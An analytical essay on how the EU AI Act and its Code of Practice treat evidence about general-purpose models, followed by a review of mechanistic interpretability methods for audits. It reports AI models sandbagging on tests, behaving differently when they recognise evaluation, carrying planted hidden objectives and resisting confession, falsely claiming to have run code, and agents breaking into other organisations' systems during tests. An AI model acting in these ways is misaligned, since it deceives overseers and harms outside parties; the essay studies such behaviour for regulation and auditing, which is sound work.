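Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the legal duties for an AI system depended on its use, such as hiring or lending, and fell mainly on the company that sold it. Language models did not fit this scheme. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a child and write software, so its developer cannot know what customers will do with it, and customers can do little about a dangerous capability that came with the model. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating. As Meyers and colleagues describe, they then kept the rules on uses and added a parallel set for models.

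Providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. A smaller group of these models carries "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread through all the products built on a model. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

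Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the main test for whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed scale for measuring this, so the article adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies to it, though users might not notice much difference between the two models.

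The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. It can also change the threshold without new legislation.

### The dispute over the threshold

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave model developers to codes of conduct. Industry groups also argued that the Act should target risky uses rather than the technology itself. They said the new rules treated products unequally, because two products with the same use could face different burdens depending on their underlying technology.

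Meyers and colleagues direct their criticism at the number. They call the reliance on compute thresholds "a significant shift away from technological neutrality" and doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk. Developers can now get strong performance from smaller models by specialising them, or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A threshold on training compute can miss such models. (The project's corporate supporters, Amazon, Microsoft and TCS, have a commercial interest in AI rules.)

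The threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that, as computing power gets cheaper, hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, find criteria based on capability, or make it quick to contest the presumption.

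Both criticisms are right about compute as a measure of danger, but compute is easier to defend as a trigger for further scrutiny. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an official can check the figure against the chips and electricity the developer paid for. A threshold based on test scores would follow risk more closely, but a developer could influence the scores, and the parties could argue for months over which tests to use. Compute is also formally fairly neutral between architectures, since each operation counts the same whatever kind of model it trains, though in practice a compute threshold favours any architecture that gets more capability from each operation.

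The researcher Atte Ojanen argues instead that the specific rules made the Act more durable. The original text was neutral, yet within two years of its publication it did not adequately cover the most important AI product on the market. Equal treatment and durability therefore do not always go together. But the rules that filled the gap contain a number that may soon be out of date, so their durability depends on whether the Commission uses its power to update that number.

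The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposite complaint, that the Act's definition of AI is too broad. Any narrower definition would have to make more distinctions between techniques, like the existing exclusion of hand-written rules.

The threshold determines who must produce evidence but not how good that evidence must be. The provider of a model just below it does not have to evaluate systemic risk unless the Commission has designated the model.

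### What the statute requires as proof

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to do adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. It is hard for a method to be both standardised and state of the art, because a protocol usually becomes standard after many laboratories have used it, and by then researchers at the frontier may have found its flaws and adopted other methods. An interpretability method that one laboratory developed recently might well reflect the state of the art without being standardised.

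Annex XI requires all providers to document the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how they trained it, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluations in detail, including the criteria, metrics, results and method for identifying the model's limitations. It may base these evaluations on public protocols or on "other evaluation methodologies", so it can include an analysis of the network's internals.

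The duty to describe a model's architecture does not conflict with neutrality, because every model has an architecture. The description also provides little evidence of safety, because saying that a model is a transformer (the usual design for language models) does not show what the network learned. The CV company's account of its design had the same limitation.

Providers can show compliance through a harmonised standard, which carries the same presumption of conformity as it does for high-risk systems. Until one exists, Article 55 lets them rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

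### The Code of Practice and its preferred tests

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security is voluntary, but a provider that signs it takes on detailed commitments. Signing gives the provider a more predictable route to compliance, though adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" that the provider has met its legal duties.

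A signatory must assess four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains the decision to the AI Office in a "Model Report".

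Measure 3.2 lists examples of evaluation methods:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks, and tests built around realistic tasks
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait in order to study it
- simulations, and substitute tests for subjects where the real material is classified

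All of these mainly produce behavioural evidence. Researchers often examine the internals of model organisms, but the Code does not mention that use. The measure also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which goes further than Article 9's requirement to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

The list consists of examples, so a signatory may use other methods. The Code's definition of a model evaluation covers any technique for assessing systemic risk, and evaluations may address a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities. A propensity is a model's tendency to do something, such as deceive users or resist changes to its goals. An analysis of activations that bears on such a tendency could therefore count as an evaluation in its own right.

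It would still be hard for such evidence to influence the final decision. For the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities. For example, a company might place a model in a higher tier once it can solve half of a set of laboratory problems. Evidence that the model has no tendency to misuse this knowledge would not move the model to a lower tier, although it could affect the company's argument that the risk is acceptable.

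The reporting rules are also better suited to tests of a model's behavior than to tests of its internals. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can form their own view of the results. This is sensible when the model answers questions in the test. But if the evaluation was a search through the model's activations, an official would learn almost nothing from five samples of text, and the Code does not specify what the provider should send instead.

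### What makes an evaluation rigorous

The Code replaces the statute's requirement for standardised protocols with a requirement that evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which is closer to the norms of experimental science.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A signatory can support it with large samples, statistical tests, controls for confounding factors, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. For instance, the signatory might document how the test environment differs from real use and vary the environment to see whether the result holds. Reproducibility means that someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Independent replication or peer review can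 show this, as can giving the AI Office enough material to repeat the evaluation.

These criteria apply equally to tests of behaviour and analyses of internals, though different criteria are hard to meet for each. A benchmark is easy to reproduce, but its external validity is often doubtful because real users do things that no test designer thought of. An outsider needs access to the weights to reproduce an analysis of activations, and the analysis's internal validity depends on whether the pattern the researchers found represents what they think it does.

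The Code lists "transparency-increasing techniques" among the ways to support internal validity. Its example is reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer, provided the traces are "representative of the model’s ‘inner workings’ and legible by evaluators". This is the closest the Code comes to describing interpretability as evidence. The techniques support a test of behaviour, for example by showing that the model got the right answer for the right reason.

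The condition in the example is hard to meet because a model can write out reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Elsewhere, the Code lists unfaithful reasoning traces among the undesirable tendencies that bad training data might cause. To check whether a trace is representative, an evaluator needs another source of information about the computation. For example, the evaluator could change the trace and see whether the answer changes, or compare the trace with the model's activations. The second method would be a use for mechanistic interpretability, which the Code does not name.

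The word "interpretability" does not appear in the Code's safety and security chapter. "Explainability" appears once, where the drafters list a lack of it as a possible source of systemic risk. The drafters therefore treated a model's opacity as a reason for concern, but did not name interpretability research, which tries to make models less opaque, as a way to address it.

### When a model may recognise the test

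Interpretability could be most useful to a signatory for a problem that is hard to solve with behavioural tests alone. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk by using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. Its examples include fine-tuning (extra training), better prompts, and giving the model more tools or more time.

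Suppose a company tests its model on 300 virology problems, having decided that a score of 50 per cent would put the model in a higher risk tier. The model solves 31 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The company's engineers then find a pattern in the model's activations that is much stronger for test questions than for ordinary requests. They suppress the pattern and run the problems again.

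If the score rises to 58 per cent, the model can do more than the first test showed, and it belongs in the higher tier. The tier depends only on what the model can do, so it doesn't matter if the engineers are wrong about what the pattern means. Perhaps the pattern had more to do with caution than with recognising tests. Any evaluator with the altered model can repeat the run and count the correct answers.

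If the score is 32 per cent, the evidence is weaker. The model may not have sandbagged in the first test, or it may recognise tests through another pattern that the engineers did not find. To make the result more convincing, the engineers could train a copy of the model to sandbag and check whether their method exposes it. Such a copy is a model organism, which is on the Code's list, and it would let them measure how often the method misses sandbagging.

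The company can include all this in its account of how it elicited the model's abilities. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for factors such as imperfect elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company that has made a serious effort to rule out sandbagging could reasonably argue for a smaller margin. The Code does not specify how much smaller, so the benefit depends on whether the company persuades the AI Office.

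Analysis of a model's activations can also be useful after something has gone wrong. When signatories report a serious incident, they must analyse its root causes, including the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs. If a model broke into another company's computers, the logs would show what it did and when. Analysing its activations might help to explain why, for instance by showing whether the model had represented the target as real.

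### Who gets access to the internals

For evaluations before release, Appendix 3.4 gives testing teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains of thought and other technical details. Gradients show how small changes inside the network would affect its output, and logits are the raw scores used to choose a language model's next token. The teams also get the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. They should have enough time, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

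The same appendix applies to independent external evaluators, whom a signatory must normally involve. A signatory need not involve them if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The qualification "as appropriate" leaves the signatory with considerable control over evaluators' access. A company could decide that its evaluators need to see only chains of thought, citing the risk that wider access would make the model easier to steal, which the Code accepts as a factor to consider. The Code gives evaluators no procedure for appealing such a decision. However, the Model Report must describe the access they received, so the AI Office could notice if it was limited.

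Guaranteed access is narrower after release. A signatory must give a sufficient number of external evaluators free access to its most capable model, a version with few safety restrictions, and any chains of thought. This requirement does not cover activations or gradients, so an outside researcher can examine a released model's internals only if the company chooses to grant access or has published the weights.

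### Where architecture affects the burden of proof

Appendix 2 lets a company do less work on a new model that resembles a "safe reference model", one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference in characteristics such as "relevant architectural details" could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. The company can then skip external evaluation for that risk.

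This is one of the few places in the Code where a model's architecture directly affects how much evidence a provider needs. Suppose a company replaces its transformer with a new design that stores information from earlier conversations inside the network, and the new model scores slightly lower on every benchmark. The company cannot rely on the scores alone. It must also consider whether the new kind of memory could, for instance, make the model harder to monitor. If it cannot rule that out, it must carry out the full assessment.

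The Code has an objective reason for treating familiar architectures more favourably, though a strict advocate of equal treatment might object. Benchmarks measure only some of what matters, so it is more plausible that two models with similar scores are similarly safe when they work in similar ways. The rule also doesn't penalise a design just for being new, since a difference matters only if it could foreseeably raise the risk.

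The advantage for established companies is harder to justify. To use a model as a reference, a company must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows this about its own models. A newcomer without an earlier model would need comparable information about another company's, possibly including the weights, which competitors seldom share.

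Signatories must also tell the AI Office about changes in technology that affect the risks or the evidence. The Code's examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, and a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. This is a practical way to deal with architecture-specific evidence, because providers can rely on reasoning traces while they are available but must tell the regulator when they stop being useful.

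### The state of the art and beyond

The Code sets a higher standard than the "generally acknowledged" state of the art that applies to high-risk systems. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and "best practice" as the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models accept as the best available. A method can therefore be state of the art before most companies have adopted it.

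Since signatories commit to evaluations and elicitation that are "at least" state of the art, the Code could come to require interpretability without naming it. If researchers showed that suppressing certain activations exposes sandbagging more reliably than fine-tuning does, a signatory that used only fine-tuning would have trouble claiming that its elicitation was state of the art. Companies should be able to foresee such a demand, but the Code does not specify who decides when a technique has become state of the art. The AI Office would therefore have to take a position in a particular case, and a court might have to review it.

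The recitals soften the duty to use the state of the art. Signatories will "often" have to use it, but may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a signatory does not need to do an elaborate study of a small model's activations if the model fails even the simplest biology questions.

Many of the Code's commitments call for "appropriate" measures, which it defines to cover best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative techniques "that go beyond the state of the art". A signatory that relies on one of these newer techniques must record why and show the AI Office that record on request. A recital adds that companies that achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means deserve recognition for advancing the field.

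A company with a promising interpretability method may therefore use it but must justify it. The Code does not specify how much the results will count. The company is still considerably better off than the CV company.

### What the Commission can examine for itself

Under Article 92 the Commission does not have to rely on the provider's evidence. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an official guide to the provision, describes two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model: to check compliance if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

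National authorities can turn to a high-risk system's source code only as a last resort, but the Commission does not face this limit when it investigates systemic risk. For a compliance check, the Commission only has to find the provider's information insufficient first.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), access can mean access to source code, to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that runs it, or "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state". If the term includes activations, as seems natural for a running neural network, the phrase fairly describes how interpretability researchers work. They read the activations, change some of them and observe the effect on the output.

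The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. Within those limits, evaluators may be given as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company cannot learn the tests and prepare its next model for them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the draft regulation for providing much-needed legal certainty.

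These rules are technology-neutral about the evidence an evaluator can request. They mention weights and system state, which are easiest to picture in a neural network, but only as examples of what access may include. An evaluator studying a very different kind of model could request whatever corresponds to them.

The regulation is much less specific about what happens to the findings. If the Commission is considering a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and may submit evidence. The response can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes that serve only as evidence don't count towards the limit, so a company could attach a long technical analysis of its network. No provision gives tests more weight than internal analysis, or less. In urgent cases the Commission may temporarily keep a model off the market on the basis of a prima facie finding that the provider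 broke the law. An alarming discovery inside a model might contribute to such a finding before the method's reliability was established, provided it pointed to a breach and not just to something strange in the network.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request information, access models, order risk reductions, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

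The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

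The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from several laboratories broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that requests to the providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also reports, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

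That judgment matters because an insufficient answer is also one of the grounds for evaluating a model under Article 92. A Commission spokesman had already mentioned stronger measures in September, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The companies may have a legal defence, as Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond its reach. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a laboratory test is still exempt if the agent escapes into a real company's network. The Code, by contrast, commits its signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office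 could have difficulty compelling developers to provide evidence about the period when they learn most about a model's internals.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a figure of 40 for everyone working on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. A small team can read reports and rerun benchmarks, but interpretability work on a frontier model requires specialists and a lot of computing power, so the office would probably have to rely on outside experts.

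The AI Office has started to define who external evaluators should be, at least those that providers hire. In July it presented 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the response as positive, with some concerns, and the office's views as provisional. The criteria cover evaluators' expertise and independence from the provider, but not which methods they should use.

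The next step is a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invites proposals on what these evaluators should be able to see. Its examples include unreleased models, training data, internal logs and advance notice of new training methods. They don't include weights or activations, but the list is open, so anyone who wants these evaluations to include interpretability can propose them.

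## What mechanistic interpretability can prove and how reliable it is

An outside evaluator who gets access to a model's activations, as the Code of Practice allows before release, still has to turn a very large set of numbers into a claim a regulator can use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called reverse engineering, in which the researcher breaks the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal.

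Breaking a network into parts is already difficult, because the parts that do distinct jobs don't match the components it was designed with. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks also solve problems in ways people would not think of. One small network learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, by using Fourier transforms, a tool from signal processing. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Many researchers therefore start instead with a concept they care about, such as deception, and look for where the network represents it.

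### Four methods and the claims they support

A probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains on a network's activations. For the X-ray system that responded to a scanner mark, the engineer would run a few thousand images through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each image by whether it has the mark, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. The probe then scores each new image. If the scores are accurate, information about the mark is present at that layer, but the network may not use it, since probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues note. A probe can still work as an alarm even if nobody understands the network, because it takes little compute to run on every request and anyone with labelled examples can measure how often it is wrong.

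Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one important respect and copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. They then measure how far this moves the network's answer towards the one it gave in the first run. A large shift supports the claim that the component helps determine which of the two answers the network gives on similar inputs.

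Both methods require the engineer to have a suspicion to test. A sparse autoencoder can help when the engineer has none. It is a second network, trained on a large number of activations, that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The output for a new input is a list of active features, perhaps including one labelled "mark in corner of image". This is a good way to get leads but is weaker as proof, because the label is a guess and the feature may not activate in some of the cases it seems to cover.

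Steering changes a network's activations while it runs. Engineers usually record activations on contrasting pairs of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and add or subtract the average difference. This shows how the change affects behaviour, so steering can support a claim such as "this model scores higher on virology problems when we suppress its representation of being tested". But a large change can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be irrelevant to its normal use.

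### The patching score and the choice of metric

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort short patient descriptions into "urgent" and "not urgent". The clean prompt describes chest pressure and pain spreading down an arm. The corrupted prompt replaces those symptoms with vaguer ones. An engineer wants to know which components of the model carry the information that leads it to label the first patient urgent.

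Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for a component *k*:

Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with *k* restored) − *F*(corrupted run)

Here *F* is the engineer's chosen measure of the answer. Dividing the score by *F*(clean run) − *F*(corrupted run) gives the share of the original effect that the component recovers.

One common choice for *F* is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "urgent" minus its raw score for "not urgent". Another is the probability of "urgent". If "urgent" and "not urgent" are the only possible answers, a logit difference of *d* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*). Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that restoring component A brings it to 3 and restoring component B brings it to 2.

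| Run | Logit difference | Share recovered | Probability of "urgent" | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | | 98.2% | |
| Corrupted | 0 | | 50.0% | |
| Corrupted, A restored | 3 | 75% | 95.3% | 94% |
| Corrupted, B restored | 2 | 50% | 88.1% | 79% |

The results differ because probability flattens out as it approaches 100 per cent. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. A component that produces half of the change in logits is therefore credited with most of the change in probability.

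Suppose the hospital's supplier tells an auditor that a component counts as important if it recovers at least 70 per cent of the effect. Only A is important by logit difference, but both A and B are important by probability, and both calculations are correct. The supplier could report logits to present a simple explanation with one component, or probabilities to show that its proposed repair to B matters. The auditor can't tell from the final report whether the supplier tried both and kept the more convenient one, so the supplier has to fix the metric and the threshold before running the experiment, as Article 9 of the AI Act already requires for tests of high-risk systems.

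With only two answers, the metrics at least both rank A above B. With three, a component can look important on one metric and have no effect on the other. Suppose the model can also answer "unclear", and on the corrupted prompt its raw scores are 0 for "urgent", 0 for "not urgent" and 2 for "unclear". The probability of "urgent" is 11 per cent. If restoring some component lowers the score for "unclear" to −2 and changes nothing else, that probability rises to 47 per cent. The component looks very important when measured by probability, but the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" is still 0.

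Lan and colleagues describe an imagined audit that uncovers this kind of mistake in a study of a model that flags heart attacks. The auditors check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and the baselines are sound, and they reproduce the main results on fresh prompts. They then recompute the scores with logit differences and find that several components that had seemed important have no effect or a negative one, so the study's central claim fails. They had missed the problem when they first reproduced the results because they used the same metric as the study.

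The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the outcome. An unnatural prompt may disturb the model in ways unrelated to chest pain, and the engineer may then credit a component with repairing that disturbance.

### What carries over to another architecture

All four methods need activations, so a company cannot use them on rule-based software. They transfer well between types of neural network. An engineer can train a probe, patch a component, fit a sparse autoencoder or steer the activations in an image classifier as well as in a language model, because the methods only require activations that the engineer can record or change.

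The results of these methods do not transfer from one model to another. A probe trained on one model's activations does not work on a model with layers of a different size, and retraining the same model may move the pattern that the probe relied on. The supplier in the hospital example would therefore have to redo its analysis for each substantially new version.

Some other tools assume more about the model's design. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into words, using the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end, to give a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. This makes sense for a transformer, whose layers all add to one running total, but it may mean little for a network built differently. Studies of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, require a model that has them.

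Researchers also know too little about how well these methods work in new settings. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies never test whether their results hold on other architectures, datasets or tasks.

### Searches for planted objectives

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps an auditor by planting a problem in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

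This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but much weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had several ways to find the answer. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists searching the training data, questioning the model and analysing its internals as complementary parts of such an audit. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

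Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a larger test by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The versions covered 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

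An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. This tool and the next two best were all behavioural, meaning that they did not look inside the model.

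Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering the model towards honesty had the lowest success rate overall, at 22.3 per cent. Steered models often admitted to misdeeds they had no tendency to commit, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

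Internal tools did help in some cases. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easier versions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features on AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two behavioural tools. Another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, was not found with any internal tool but was found nearly every time with a behavioural one.

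Sometimes a tool gave a useful clue and the agent failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming exercises, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might do better. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the limits of the methods, but they are a fair warning that an unpractised auditor may make poor use of a list of features.

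Simple alternatives can also outperform interpretability in other practical work. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They also note that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, and that most methods need access to weights that developers of the leading models keep private. Other results favour examining a model's internals. A 2025 study cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models trained to sandbag.

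All these figures depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained replacements for 80 models that other researchers had each trained to follow a secret decision rule. The replacements followed the same rules. The original models had lost some ability to hold a normal conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the unaltered model's. The replacements were closer to normal. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better the logit lens tended to recover its secret rule. In a second collection, of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and logit lens performance was 0.76.

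These are correlations in small models, but they suggest that a damaged test model can make a method look worse than it is. A test model can also make a method look better than it is, because narrow training often leaves obvious traces in the activations, which make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. An auditor who reports that a method finds 60 per cent of planted problems therefore also has to report how they were planted, and the figure may still not apply to the model under review.

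### Whether a model recognises a test

Companies have gone furthest in using evidence from models' internals to check whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, much as some diesel cars once detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Ordinary tests are poorly suited to showing whether it explains a model's good behaviour.

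A model's suspicion that it is being tested is sometimes visible in what it writes. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model had opportunities for blackmail and worse, because the model so often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The company did "not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). An outside reader of the transcripts could have reached the same conclusion.

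Evaluation awareness is harder to detect when the model doesn't write that it suspects a test. Anthropic has looked for such cases with natural language autoencoders, which describe the activation at one point in a text in ordinary English. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reproduces figures from the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected organisations in April 2026. The activations alone suggested awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, and the model's words alone did in 0.8 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. On these figures, someone who read only the text would have missed most of the cases.

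A method that detected test awareness everywhere would be worthless, so its results on tests need to be compared with its results in ordinary use. The blogger jeibros reports in *claude knows when youre testing it* that Anthropic's researchers found signs that the model was aware of being tested, without saying so, in under 1 per cent of real conversations and in 16 to 26 per cent of safety evaluations. When they rewrote test prompts to sound more like real users, the signal fell. A working detector should behave this way, but it could also be responding to the prompts' artificial style without the model having concluded that it was being tested.

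Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more ambitious use, in which an AI investigator compared transcripts with English descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the two diverged. Other instances of Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the new version won decisively. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

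This finding is convincing mostly because nobody needs the activations to confirm it. The model had no tool for running code, so the claim was false. The activations also show that the model represented the claim as false, which suggests fabrication rather than confusion and may call for a different remedy.

Another finding in the same document has no such support. Over many simulated months, the model gave sensible advice to a user who had become dependent on it, while the descriptions of its activations included "reward-model scoring example". Neither the prompts nor the model's outputs mentioned grading. The description may well be right, and much later the model's visible reasoning briefly included the possibility that the scenario was a test. But a regulator would have to trust the translation from activations to English, and a fluent description can contain details that were not in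 the activation.

Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant alignment problem. The analysis mainly covered transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model, so it shows that these patterns can occur but not how often they occur in the released model.

The company has since published such rates for a later model. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a specific choice by the model. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious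 gap for a regulator, who needs to know whether the model would have acted worse in those tests if it had not believed it was being tested.

Steering can address that question, and Anthropic has used it before. In 2025, researchers found that features related to evaluations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more active during training, and they steered along those features to see what would change (Hua, *tim hua s shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

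Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or its representation of being tested may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, in which case the representation would also be active when a real criminal makes a request, and suppressing it makes the model worse at detecting them. The experiment shows that the representation affects behaviour but doesn't settle which interpretation is right. A study of real requests for misuse might settle it, if the same representation was active there too.

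### Two explanations of one network

Each of these uses assumes that the researchers have interpreted the network correctly. A dispute over a very small network shows how hard it can be to know whether they have. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, each with an exact answer.

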